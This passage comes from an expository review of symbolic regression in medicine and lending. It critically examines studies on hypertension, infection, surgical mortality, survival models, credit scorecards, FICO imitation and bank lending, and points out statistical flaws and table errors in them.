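The weights add up inside s, so each feature multiplies the patient's odds by e raised to its weight. For example, a hypothetical woman has seen her doctor five times while taking three drugs, and has a mean systolic pressure of 135 and a highest calcium reading of 10.3. A second woman has never taken three drugs, has a mean systolic pressure of 125 and a highest calcium reading of 9.5, and matches the first on the other three features. Their sums differ by 1.33 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.68, and e^2.68 is about 14.6, so the first woman's odds of resistant hypertension are 14.6 times as high. If the second woman's probability were 5%, the first woman's would be 43%.

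By the same arithmetic, a patient with a mean pressure of 128.7 has 2.6 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient at 128.5. This is a weakness, because no doctor would treat them differently. La Cava and colleagues suggest that a later version should use rounder cut-offs, such as 130 for blood pressure and 10 for calcium.

The team, which included a hypertension specialist, judged that the formula matches what experts look for. They investigated the calcium term because it surprised them. Patients with resistant hypertension had 4.4 times the odds of a high calcium reading, and high readings were more common in patients who had spent longer on thiazide diuretics, a common type of blood-pressure drug. Overactive parathyroid glands also raise calcium and are associated with high blood pressure. The term may therefore reflect heavy treatment or another disease, and doctors shouldn't read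 it as a cause of resistant hypertension.

Much of the formula restates the definition of the condition, which depends on the number of drugs and on blood pressure. That is fine for sorting health records, but it makes the task easier than forecasting an illness. The physicians' definition also excludes patients who already had heart failure or chronic kidney disease, but the formula omits this rule and wrongly flagged some of them. Longer formulas on the Pareto front included related variables but did worse on the held-out data. The researchers think more training cases might have changed which formula was chosen.

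With a probability cut-off of 0.40, the formula had a sensitivity of 0.62 and a precision of 0.70 among the randomly chosen test patients, assuming that 7.5% of patients have resistant hypertension. Among 1,000 patients, 75 would have the condition. The formula would flag about 66 people, 46 of them correctly, and miss 29. About nine of those flagged would have primary aldosteronism, if the usual estimate that it affects one in five patients with resistant hypertension holds.

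#### Other practices and other diseases

La Cava and colleagues also trained FEAT on patients from 70% of the primary-care practices and tested it on patients from the rest. Its AUPRC for resistant hypertension barely changed, at 0.77. The random forest's fell by 0.05 to about 0.85, still higher than FEAT's. For high blood pressure with low potassium, FEAT overtook the random forest, with an AUPRC of 0.92 against 0.88. Of the clinical studies here, this one comes closest to testing at another site, but all the practices belonged to the same health system.

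A separate experiment covered 25 diagnoses in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with 35,621 patients for training and 6,281 for testing. FEAT averaged an AUROC of 0.72 with at most ten features, compared with 0.68 for logistic regression with ten. Logistic regression needed 100 features to reach 0.72. FEAT reached 0.74 with 100 features, though a formula that long would be hard for most people to read. A neural network designed for time series reached 0.77.

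Experts designed some of the hypertension variables, such as the number of visits while taking three drugs, whereas an automatic procedure produced the MIMIC-III variables. The researchers think expert-designed variables would have improved some of the MIMIC-III results. If so, much of the readability and accuracy in the hypertension study came from work doctors did before the search began.

### Rare outcomes and several goals at once

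Death within a year of planned surgery is rare, and a rare outcome makes ordinary accuracy misleading. Suppose that 14 of 238 patients die. A model that predicts survival for everyone is right 94.1% of the time. A model that flags 20 patients, ten of whom die, is also right 94.1% of the time, because its ten false alarms cancel out the ten deaths it finds. The F1 score separates the two models. It combines precision and sensitivity and ignores the patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged:

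F1 = 2·(true alarms) / (2·(true alarms) + false alarms + missed cases).

The model that flags nobody has an F1 of 0, and the other has an F1 of 20/34, or 0.59.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalises predicted probabilities that are far from what happened. When most patients survive, most of the penalty comes from the survivors. Even for a frail patient, an accurate probability of death may be 30%, and a model that flags only patients above 50% will miss all such cases. A formula that finds the deaths but overstates the risks can have a worse cross-entropy than one that predicts a low risk for everybody, so a search that used only cross-entropy would discard it.

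Multi-objective symbolic regression treats cross-entropy, F1 and sometimes formula size as separate goals, and keeps the whole Pareto front. The search therefore keeps a formula that identifies the deaths and can build new formulas from it. The user then chooses a formula from the front based on how many false alarms they will accept.

Lowering the cut-off from 50% to, say, 10% can give other models some of the same benefit more simply. A comparison of F1 scores is fair only if their cut-offs have been tuned too.

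#### Infection in intensive care

When doctors suspect a bloodstream infection, they often have to choose antibiotics two or three days before the blood culture results arrive. Ferrari, Arina and colleagues (2024), in *Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance*, tried to predict those results from data available on admission to intensive care at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. They started with more than 5,000 patients and dropped everyone with a missing value, which left 1,142, of whom 132 had an infection. They also tried to predict whether the bacteria would resist at least one drug.

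The researchers compared multi-objective symbolic regression with ten other methods, including logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. In predicting infection, the formula with the best F1 scored 0.42, while no other method scored above 0.14. The formula with the best AUROC reached 0.79, against 0.61 for the best other method. In predicting resistance, one formula had both the best F1, 0.44, and the best AUROC, 0.86. The best scores among the other methods were 0.22 and 0.66. These formulas used three to six variables. The researchers also trained every method after adding artificial patients with the rare outcome. The formulas then used 2 to 22 variables and had lower F1 scores.

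Some of the published figures in the infection table can't be right. The formula with the best F1 is listed with a precision of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 0.35, which would give an F1 of 0.50, but the table reports 0.42. The numbers are consistent if they were put under the wrong headings and the formula has a specificity of 0.87 (the share of uninfected patients it doesn't flag), a sensitivity of 0.54 and a precision of 0.35. It would then find about 14 of the roughly 26 infected patients in the test set and raise about 26 false alarms.

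The table also wrongly gives most of the rival models a specificity of zero. A model with zero specificity would flag every uninfected patient, but these models were about 88% accurate, and 88% of the patients had no infection. They must have flagged almost nobody, so their specificity was close to 1. Ferguson and colleagues repeat the error when they write that the formulas were the only models besides decision trees with a specificity above zero.

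The patient data also seem to contain an error. A normal white-cell count is roughly 4 to 11, but the average is 14.7 in uninfected patients and 264 in infected ones, with a standard deviation of 2,884 in the infected group. A single value of about 33,000 among the 132 infected patients would produce almost exactly that group's average and standard deviation. The formulas take each variable on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researchers included the extreme value when they set that scale, nearly every real white-cell count would fall in the bottom 0.1% of it, and no method could learn much from the scaled values.

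The competing models' low F1 scores also suggest that they used the standard 50% cut-off. Logistic regression, for instance, found only 3% of the infections. The differences in AUROC are more persuasive, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. But the researchers chose the formulas with the highest AUROC and F1 from a whole front, and if they used the test scores to choose them, luck would inflate the results. They did no external validation and present the study as a proof of concept.

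#### Death within a year of surgery

Some of the same researchers used the same method in *Mortality prediction after major surgery in a mixed population through machine learning* (Arina, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025). The patients were about to have major planned surgery, other than heart surgery, at University College London Hospitals. All had taken an exercise test on a stationary bicycle that measured their breathing and oxygen use. Of 2,145 patients, 1,190 had complete data, and 66 of those died within a year.

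With 85 clinical and fitness variables to choose from, the formula had a sensitivity of 0.911 and an F1 of 0.712 on the test set, close to its F1 of 0.725 in training. AdaBoost, an ensemble method, fell from an F1 of 0.847 in training to 0.386 in testing, a clear sign of overfitting. With the fitness data alone, the formula's F1 was only 0.343.

The test set contained only 14 deaths. A sensitivity of 0.911 means the formula identified about 13 of them, and allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 66% to nearly 100%. Arina and colleagues averaged ten test runs, each on a random 90% of the test patients, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty much because every run draws on the same 14 deaths. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction*, a 2026 review, lists 11 studies of death within 30 or 90 days of surgery, with a median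 of 3,182 patients and a maximum of 223,214.

The formulas are probably hard to read. Arina and colleagues put them in an appendix and used SHAP to find which variables mattered most. These were measures of breathing efficiency during exercise, along with body-mass index, and they counted for more than the type of surgery. A short formula should show which variables matter without a separate explanation.

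### Survival formulas

The Cox model is the standard tool for estimating how long a patient will live. It gives each patient a hazard, the risk of dying at a given moment for someone who has survived until then. The hazard is a baseline shared by all patients, multiplied by e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …). A ten-point change in a variable therefore multiplies the hazard by the same amount whatever the variable's starting value.

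A standard Cox model assumes that a given change in a variable multiplies a patient's risk by the same factor, whatever the starting value. This assumption is a poor fit for the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, because a fall from 30% to 20% is much more dangerous than a fall from 60% to 50%. In *Combining symbolic regression with the Cox proportional hazards model improves prediction*, Wilstrup and Cave (2022) searched for better nonlinear terms for the Cox model using the QLattice, a program sold by their employer, Abzu. Their data covered 299 heart-failure patients in Faisalabad, Pakistan, 96 of whom died during a follow-up of up to 285 days.

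They chose three variables that earlier work had found significant, and let the QLattice try four functions on each one: the reciprocal, exponential, logarithm and square root. The Cox model that they then fitted multiplies the baseline hazard by

exp(0.014·e^(0.056·A) + 0.537/E − 1.515/C),

where A is age, E is the ejection fraction as a decimal and C is blood creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function when it is high. By this formula, a fall in E from 0.60 to 0.50 multiplies the hazard by 1.2, and a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 multiplies it by 2.4. The ordinary Cox model gives 1.6 in both cases. Wilstrup and Cave add that 1/E can be read as the average number of heartbeats that blood spends in the chamber.

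The gain in accuracy was small. The C-index, which is like AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by survival time, rose from 0.72 to 0.75. An earlier Cox model that used all the variables without transforming them had an AUROC of 0.81 for death within about 250 days, compared with 0.82 for the new model at 285 days. The formulas therefore let the researchers drop most of the variables but barely improved on the best existing prediction. Wilstrup and Cave describe no separate test set, so even this small gain may shrink on new patients.

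One of their intermediate formulas goes badly wrong just outside the data. For the ejection fraction alone, with E now in percent, the QLattice returned

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(2.1 − 1.6/(0.066·E − 0.89))).

The predicted risk is 25% for a patient at 38% and 83% for a patient at 20%. But the denominator reaches zero at about 13.5%, and the predicted risk is almost 100% just above that point and almost zero just below it. The lowest value in the data was 14%, so the fault did not show up there. The final Cox model avoids it by using plain 1/E.

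Rovito and Virgolin (2025), in *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, ran a more careful comparison on five medical data sets, with 50 random splits of each into training and test data. Their program evolves several short expressions at once, each with at most seven nodes, and adds them up inside a Cox model. It looks for accurate formulas that use few variables. The table gives the median C-index on the test data:

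| Data set (number of observations) | Formula with 3 variables | Formula with most variables | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease (1,945) | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients (9,105) | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| Framingham heart study (11,627) | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Breast cancer (2,509) | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.671 |
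| Breast cancer, relapse (2,509) | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.617 | 0.621 |

On four of the five datasets, a formula with three variables came within 0.02 of the best black-box model. On three of those four, it did slightly better than the formula with the most variables, which had overfitted. The formulas usually beat ordinary Cox models with the same number of variables, but the Cox model did better on the seriously ill patients with five or more variables. Of the clinical studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that a short formula can predict real outcomes almost as well as a black-box model.

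The formulas are not always easy to interpret, though, and Rovito and Virgolin don't try to. One of their three-variable formulas for liver disease contains the term 0.174·log|log|x₁||. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so the program adds a tiny number to avoid an error. As a result, this term alone makes the hazard about 24 times lower at x₁ = 1 than at x₁ = 1.1, which can't be a real biological effect. A reader can find this dip by inspecting the formula, but not by checking only the C-index.

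### Cut-offs in formulas

Doctors often use cut-offs. The Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, which hospital staff can add up by hand, gives 0 points for fewer than 21 breaths a minute, 8 points from 21, 12 from 24, 15 from 26 and 22 from 29. It also uses cut-offs for heart rate, diastolic pressure (the lower reading) and age, making 11 in all.

Arithmetic, logarithms and exponentials produce smooth curves, so a formula needs many operations to imitate a sudden step. For example, 1/(1 + exp(a·(b − x))) climbs from 0 to 1 around x = b, more abruptly when a is larger, but uses ten nodes. Eleven such steps would need 110 nodes, even before the points are attached, while PySR's default limit is 30. The cut-offs are also hard to find in such a formula because they are spread over several constants. Perfectly sharp steps are difficult to optimise numerically. If the cut-off moves from 21.2 to 21.4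 and no patient lies between the two, the error doesn't change, so the optimiser has no slope to follow.

#### If-then splits

Aldeia and colleagues added if-then splits to symbolic regression in their program Brush. A split has a condition, an expression to use when the condition holds, and another to use when it doesn't. Brush first fits the constants in the condition. It then tries possible cut-offs and picks the one that makes outcomes as uniform as possible within each of the two groups. Last, it fits each of the two expressions on the patients who reach it. This avoids the problem with slopes because the optimiser never has to adjust a cut-off.

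They tested Brush on 10,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, with 77 variables per visit. The task was to identify patients with a high score on the triage scale above (12 points or more) or on a simplified version of the Modified Early Warning Score, a similar scale. On the triage score, Brush had an AUPRC of 0.99, compared with 0.78 without splits. But an ordinary decision tree also scored 0.99, with an average of 38 nodes against 74 for Brush.

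Splits are more useful when a problem combines steps and slopes. Mean arterial pressure is one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Brush reproduced this formula perfectly with about 13 nodes, whereas the decision tree needed over 11,000 to reach an R² of 0.81.

This test measures how well Brush imitates a score. The researchers computed both scores from measurements that Brush also received, so the outcomes contain no noise, and a near-perfect result doesn't show which patients later deteriorated. The printed formula for the triage score has 62 nodes and immediately classifies anyone with 21 or more breaths a minute as high-risk. Under the actual score, however, a young patient with 22 breaths a minute and no other abnormal sign has 8 points, below the limit of 12. The formula also includes a term for blood oxygen, which the score doesn't use. Aldeia and colleagues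 think this term may be an artefact.

#### Cut-offs in physical units

Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, turned the smooth step into a single building block. Their gate, 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − b))), has a cut-off b and a steepness a. The program tunes these constants by making random changes and keeping those that reduce the error on held-back data, which works even where the slope is zero.

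The search runs on standardised variables, so the program converts each cut-off back into ordinary units by multiplying it by the variable's standard deviation and adding the mean. If systolic pressure averages 124 mmHg with a standard deviation of 20, a cut-off of 0.1 becomes 126 mmHg, which a doctor can compare directly with a guideline.

Deng and colleagues did this for 13 measurements from two intensive-care databases and an American health survey. Four of the learned cut-offs came within 10% of the guideline and three more within 20%. These are some of the medians over repeated runs:

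| Measurement | Learned cut-off | Guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | 99 | 100 | 1% |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.9 | 65 | 8% |
| Blood oxygen saturation (%) | 76 | 92 | 17% |
| Triglycerides, a blood fat (mg/dL) | 29.9 | 150 | 80% |
| Lactate (mmol/L), in one intensive-care database | 4.7 | 2.0 | 136% |

Percentage difference is a crude measure of agreement. The oxygen cut-off is within 20% of the guideline value, yet it would classify a patient at 80% saturation, who is in serious danger, as safe. The lactate cut-off looks worse by this measure but might be a reasonable alarm for the sickest patients. On its own, it identifies 18% of the high-risk patients and correctly classifies about 98% of the others, while the guideline value identifies 77% and correctly classifies about 82%. The triglyceride cut-off fails because nearly everyone is above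 it. Deng and colleagues reject it, and they could see the problem at a glance because the cut-off is in familiar units.

The gates reduced accuracy considerably. On the first intensive-care database, formulas with gates had an average R² of 0.82, against 0.87 for PySR and 0.95 for RILS-ROLS, the best symbolic program in the test. At separating high-risk from low-risk patients, EBMs had an AUROC above 0.99 on all three data sets, while the gated formulas averaged 0.84, 0.52 and 0.71. The gated formulas' results were also unstable. In a separate comparison with a clinical scoring tool, with the same databases and search budget, their average AUROC was 0.93 on the first database and 0.88 on the second, rather than 0.84 and 0.52.

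As with Brush, the outcomes were scores calculated from the same variables the models received, which is probably why the EBMs were almost perfect. The cut-offs therefore show where a formula divides patients by score, and doctors can't use them to determine the lactate level at which patients start to die.

### Why the added value remains unproven

The largest advantages for symbolic regression come from the studies with the weakest tests. Arina and colleagues report nearly twice the F1 of the best rival, but based on only 14 deaths. Ferrari and colleagues report about three times the rivals' F1 for infection, but based on about 26 cases and a table that contains errors. In studies with larger test sets or many repeated splits, such as those by La Cava and colleagues and by Rovito and Virgolin, the formulas usually matched or modestly beat other readable models, but they did no better than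 the random forest.

None of these studies tested a finished formula in another health system. Deng and colleagues used a database that covers many hospitals, but they fitted new formulas to it. Most of the studies also did not compare symbolic regression with strong interpretable models. Only Deng and colleagues included EBMs, which performed best by a wide margin.

Ferguson and colleagues reach a similar judgement in their 2026 overview. They say symbolic regression has scarcely been tested in healthcare, warn against over-optimism, and advise researchers to check any formula on external data and ask whether its relationships make sense. They still see promise, particularly for improving equations that doctors already use. In kidney-transplant patients, for example, an evolved equation for kidney function was accurate and had less bias when function was poor. Such equations may be a better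 place to start than intensive-care records, because they need few inputs, doctors measure those inputs in much the same way everywhere, and researchers can compare a new equation with an established one.

Another hospital could easily test a published formula, since it needs only the equation and its own records, but the variables may not mean the same thing there. For example, the hypertension formula of La Cava and colleagues adds 0.42 if the notes mention hypertension more than 40 times. That count depends on how much doctors type and how many years of notes the system holds, as well as on the patient's blood pressure.

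## Studies on lending, banking and market data

Consumer lenders had settled on logistic regression by the 1990s. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that it is still the dominant model of default, mainly because people can read it. A formula from symbolic regression is worth adopting only if it outperforms logistic regression and comes close to gradient-boosted trees. Some lenders can't simply switch to the trees because they owe refused applicants a reason.

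### The scorecard

Lenders usually turn their logistic regression into a scorecard. They cut each variable into ranges and give each range a "weight of evidence":

ln(share of all good borrowers in the range ÷ share of all defaulters in the range).

Suppose 180 of 900 past borrowers who repaid (20%) and 50 of 100 who defaulted (50%) had used more than 80% of their card limits. That range of card use has a weight of ln(0.20/0.50), or −0.92. Logistic regression multiplies each variable's weight by a fitted coefficient and adds up the results. Lenders often rescale the total so that 20 points double the odds of repayment. With a coefficient of 1, being in this range lowers an applicant's score by 26 points, and a clerk can add up the score by hand.

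A scorecard gives each range of a variable its own weight, so it can fit a curved relationship. It would miss an interaction between variables, such as heavy card use being a worse sign in people with a short credit history. Symbolic regression could find such an interaction. But analysts already supply many useful combinations as variables, such as debt divided by income, so symbolic regression has less to discover in lending than in physics.

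Recent studies differ widely on how far scorecards trail boosted trees. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used one data set from Taiwan and one from East Africa. Cristescu and Giordano (2025), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default*, used loan data that accompany a textbook. The AUROCs in the first two rows below are calculated from the differences that Kanziga and colleagues report.

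| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, credit default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.056 |
| East Africa, bank-account ownership | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.019 |
| Textbook loans, default | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

The gap between XGBoost and the scorecard is most typical on the Taiwanese data, where XGBoost ranks a defaulter as riskier than a good borrower in about 78 of 100 random pairs, and the scorecard does so in about 72. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles gained three to five points over logistic regression. Their East African figures concern who has a bank account, which they use as a stand-in for default because no public African default data include enough information about the borrowers.

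The largest gap, reported by Cristescu and Giordano, is the least reliable. They had 3,364 loans with complete records, including 300 defaults. Their sensitivities of 0.63, 0.77 and 0.80 match finding 19, 23 and 24 of 30 defaults, so the test set was probably a tenth of the data. With 30 defaults, a model that finds 23 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 58% to 90%. They also don't describe binning the variables, so their logistic regression was probably weaker than a scorecard used in practice.

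Even a performance gap of a few points between models is worth money to a bank. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that better models for predicting default could cut the capital that regulators require by 12.4% to 17%.

Other readable models may already perform as well as black-box ones. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and used SHAP to rank the variables. They kept the top ten, cutting the number of variables by 88.5%, and trained two readable models on them, an EBM and a penalised logistic tree regression. The second adds yes-or-no variables from trees with one or two splits to a logistic regression. They report that both models performed about as well as XGBoost. If that holds for other lenders, formulas from symbolic regression have to compete with EBMs as well as scorecards.

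Kanziga and colleagues instead kept the scorecard and trained boosted trees to correct its errors. If the scorecard gives a 20% risk and the trees subtract 5 points, the scorecard's share of the prediction is 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. On the Taiwanese data this hybrid matched XGBoost, but the scorecard's share reached 90% for only 6.3% of borrowers. The hybrid therefore recovers the accuracy by making many predictions partly opaque. In the East African data, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction with a scorecard share below 70%.

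### Imitating the FICO score

Most American lenders use the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and has a secret formula. In *Evolving Transparent Credit Risk Models*, Sotiropoulos, Koronakos and Solanakis (2024) tried to imitate it with genetic programming. They started with more than two million loans that Lending Club approved between 2007 and 2019 and kept 295,788 after cleaning. The main experiment used four variables: income, debt-to-income ratio, the unpaid balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and utilisation (that balance as a share of the borrower's credit limits).

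A single model for all borrowers did badly, so they split the data. They sorted borrowers into 20 groups by their true FICO score, worked out each group's average profile, and divided each group into 13 layers by distance from that average. They then trained a separate model on each layer. These are test R² values for the four-variable models:

| Layer | Formula | Support vector machine | Neural network | Regression tree |
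|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to the average) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 13 (furthest away) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Over all 13 layers, the formulas average 0.49 and the support vector machines 0.77. Every rival was significantly better in the researchers' own tests, although they call the formulas' accuracy comparable in the abstract. The average absolute errors follow the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's error was 0.050 in the first layer and 0.112 in the last, against 0.047 and 0.078 for the support vector machine. The paper also reports root-mean-square errors for the rivals that are smaller than their average absolute errors, which is mathematically impossible.

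The 0.84 is misleading because the researchers used the FICO scores to choose the borrowers. Suppose people with a score of 700 have utilisations from 10% to 90% and average 50%, while people with 750 average 30%. Utilisation is then a poor guide to the score. But if we keep only the people closest to their own group's average, nearly everyone at 700 has a utilisation near 50% and nearly everyone at 750 has one near 30%, so utilisation seems to determine the score. A lender can't select new applicants this way, because knowing how close an applicant is to their group's average requires the FICO score that the formula is supposed to estimate.

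#### Reading the formula

The formula for the first layer is

score = 0.895 − 1.718·tanh(tanh(U − tanh(B))),

where U is utilisation from 0 to 1, and B is the unpaid balance divided by $1,696,796, the largest balance in the data. With ten nodes, it is short enough for most readers, and working through it shows several things that the R² does not.

The formula depends almost entirely on utilisation, because the average balance of about $16,500 makes B about 0.01. If 0 stands for a FICO score of 660 and 1 for 850, a borrower with the average balance gets a score of about 740 at 30% utilisation and 672 at 60%.

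The formula also gives scores below 660 once utilisation passes about 67%, though Lending Club accepted nobody with a score that low. Utilisation averages 51% with a standard deviation of 24 points, so probably about a quarter of the borrowers are above 67%. The first layer may contain few of them, which would explain why the fitting didn't correct the problem.

Finally, the balance seems to have the wrong sign, because a larger balance raises the score at a fixed utilisation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that the two variables move together. If somebody with a $20,000 limit goes from owing $10,000 to $12,000, U rises by 0.10 and B by only 0.001, and the score falls by about 19 points. Two people with the same utilisation and different balances must have different limits, and lenders tend to give higher limits to people they trust. The sign is therefore reasonable, but an applicant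 who read the formula one variable at a time might conclude that borrowing more helps.

With twelve variables to choose from, the search returned a formula with three, and the first layer's R² rose only to 0.85. Apart from a tiny constant, this formula is

score = 0.36·exp(M − 2U − C),

where C is the ratio of all balances to all limits and M is the number of months since the last missed payment, scaled from 0 to 1. M has an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which is possible only if most values are near 0 or 1. It probably works as a switch that separates people with a recent missed payment from people with none on record, although the formula makes it look like a gradual effect.

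#### What the imitation leaves out

A formula that reproduced FICO scores perfectly would predict default only as well as FICO does. Sotiropoulos and colleagues suggest turning their estimated score into a probability of default by looking up how often borrowers with similar scores defaulted, but in their data the default rate didn't fall steadily as the score rose. The data also record who repaid, so the team could have searched for a formula that predicts default directly.

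The data also includes only borrowers whom Lending Club had approved. The company required a FICO score above 660 and, for people applying alone, debts of no more than 40% of income, so the formula hasn't been fitted to the applicants whom a lender would find hardest to judge. Approval can distort the pattern even inside the permitted range. If a lender accepts people with high utilisation only when something unrecorded is reassuring, such as a long relationship with the bank, high utilisation will look safer in the data than it is among applicants. Every model trained on approved loans has this problem, including scorecards. Some lenders reduce it by approving a small random sample of people they would normally refuse.

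Other researchers have used genetic programming to classify borrowers directly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues review several of these studies. One found that genetic programming was about as accurate as logistic regression, support vector machines and boosted trees. In another, it beat decision trees but only matched logistic regression and a neural network. In a third, a classifier that combined if-then rules with a formula beat logistic regression. On this evidence, an evolved formula usually does about as well as the model lenders already have.

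### Formulas inside larger models

Some recent credit models use evolved formulas as components. In *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evolve features and feed them into a logistic regression, much as FEAT did for the hypertension data. Each candidate model has ten features. Crossover and mutation can ruin a good feature, so after each change the program restores the original with a probability of five times the feature's share of total importance. A feature with a 2% share is restored one time in ten, and one with a 20% share is always restored.

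Zhang and colleagues report that this protection improved the search on 98 regression problems and on two classic credit data sets, one Australian and one German. Both credit sets are small, with 690 and 1,000 applicants, so the researchers cut the search from 100 rounds to 30 to avoid overfitting. They averaged the probabilities from the 100 best models to steady the predictions. Each model has ten features, so the final score depends on 1,000 evolved features, too many for anyone to read. A lender could pick one of the 100 models and read its ten features, but could infer little about that model's accuracy from the accuracy of the average.

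In stacking, one model combines the predictions of several others. *Stacking-based heterogeneous genetic programming for interpretable credit risk evaluation* (2026) uses genetic programming to write the combining formula. An invented example is 0.7·p₁ + 0.3·max(p₂, p₃), where each p is the probability of default from a different classifier. On a data set of millions of records, the method had a higher AUROC than XGBoost, LightGBM and two other strong models. It also beat stacking with logistic regression as the combining model, while using fewer classifiers.

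The combining formula is readable, but its inputs are not, since p₁ may itself come from hundreds of trees. An applicant who learns that p₁ raised the risk still can't tell whether income or missed payments had any effect. The paper adds SHAP values, but these show only how much each classifier contributed. A bank's model checker does benefit from having fewer classifiers to test.

*ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) uses the formula itself as the classifier. It scores each class, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", with a sum of terms like α·x₁^β₁·x₂^β₂, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent fits the constants and exponents, with a penalty that pushes exponents towards zero and so removes variables. Lumadjeng and colleagues report accuracy competitive with established methods on benchmark data, and use the formulas in a fraud-detection case study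 to reveal peculiarities of the data.

If a score has only one term, its exponents are easy to interpret. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling a variable doubles the score. But the exponents apply to rescaled variables, because the program first makes every variable positive, for example by rescaling it to run from 1 to 10. If incomes from $0 to $180,000 are rescaled this way, doubling an income from $40,000 to $80,000 raises the rescaled value from 3 to 5, a factor of only 1.67. A reader who applies the exponent to dollars will overstate the effect of a raise, much as the standardised data obscured Kepler's law.

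### How much a lender loses on a default

A bank also needs to estimate loss given default, the share of a loan that it fails to recover. If a $10,000 loan has a 2% probability of default and a 45% loss given default, the expected loss is $90.

In the one comparison that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite, a 2023 master's thesis by Tuoremaa at Umeå University, symbolic regression predicted losses no better than three simpler models. The method added up several evolved formulas. The simpler models were a regression tree, an ordinary regression on losses transformed from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and beta regression, which is designed for outcomes between 0 and 1.

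A single thesis is weak evidence, but the result has a plausible explanation. Banks often recover nearly all of a defaulted loan or very little of it. Suppose half the loans lose 5% and half lose 85%, and the recorded variables barely distinguish the two groups. The prediction that minimizes squared error is then about 45% for every loan, even though almost no loan has a loss near that figure, and a more flexible formula can't improve on it much.

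### Lending by Turkish banks

Bumin, Özçalıcı and Ertuğrul, in *Integrating Multi-Criteria Methodology with Symbolic Regression on Loan Modelling in Banking Sector*, modelled the total lending of Turkey's banks. They had monthly figures from January 2004 to September 2024 for loans, assets, deposits, equity and profit. They trained PySR on the first 216 months and tested it on the last 33. The formula they chose, in millions of lira, is

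loans = (assets − 93,973)^1.93 / deposits.

With the average assets and deposits of the test months, 18.6 and 11.3 trillion lira, it gives loans of about 9.5 trillion, which is also the true average. Four of the 15 formulas that PySR returned show the usual trade-off:

| Formula | Size | Average error in training | Average error in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| loans = deposits | 1 | 24.8% | 17.4% |
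| The chosen formula | 7 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| A formula with a nested exponential | 14 | 2.4% | 198.8% |
| The longest formula | 20 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The 198.8% comes from inflation. That formula subtracts exp(assets^¼ / 4), which was at most about 1 trillion lira in the training months. By the end of the test period, inflation had more than tripled the banks' assets and the term had grown to about 117 trillion, while actual loans were around 15 trillion. A reader could have predicted this failure from the formula, because it contains an exponential of a quantity that keeps growing.

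Bumin and colleagues conclude that loans depend strongly on assets and deposits. This relationship is partly a result of accounting, because loans are a large part of a bank's assets. The formula also uses assets and deposits from the same month as the loans, so a bank would have to forecast both before using it to forecast next year's lending.

Their interpretation of the exponent also needs care. For private banks, where the formula is similar, they write that a 1% rise in assets raises loans by about 1.92%, but this holds only if deposits stay the same. If deposits also rise by 1%, loans rise by about 0.92%. They also advise banks to attract more deposits to lend more, although deposits are in the denominator. In the formula for the whole sector, an extra lira of deposits that also adds a lira to assets is associated with about 0.15 lira of extra lending. This is weak support for the advice,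 and the formula describes only an association.

#### The comparison with other models

Bumin and colleagues compared the formula with six other methods, including ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own past, and LSTM, a neural network for sequences. In their table, the formula has an error of 3.3%, and ARIMA, the best of the six others, has 4.7%. The table can't be right, because it also gives ARIMA an average error of 0.11 trillion lira. Loans were never below 4.96 trillion in the test months, so that error is at most 2.3%. The article also gives the support vector machine an adjusted R² of −473,055 in the text and 0.86 in the table.

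The formula's reported error is probably too low, because the test months seem to have influenced which formula the researchers chose. They tried 288 combinations of PySR settings and ranked them by error. One combination has an average error of 0.66 trillion lira and an average percentage error of 5.8%. Loans never exceeded 4.9 trillion lira in the training months, so an average error of 0.66 trillion in those months would be at least 13%. The errors in the ranking must therefore come from the test months. The final 3.3% is the error of the best formula from the best of the 288 combinations, measured on the same data that helped to pick the settings.

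### Trading signals

Choosing the best of many attempts is a much worse problem in financial markets. A trading signal is a formula for deciding what to buy and sell, usually from past prices and volumes. A simple example is a rule to buy the shares that fell most over the last five days. Genetic programming can produce millions of such formulas and score each by the profit it would have made in the past.

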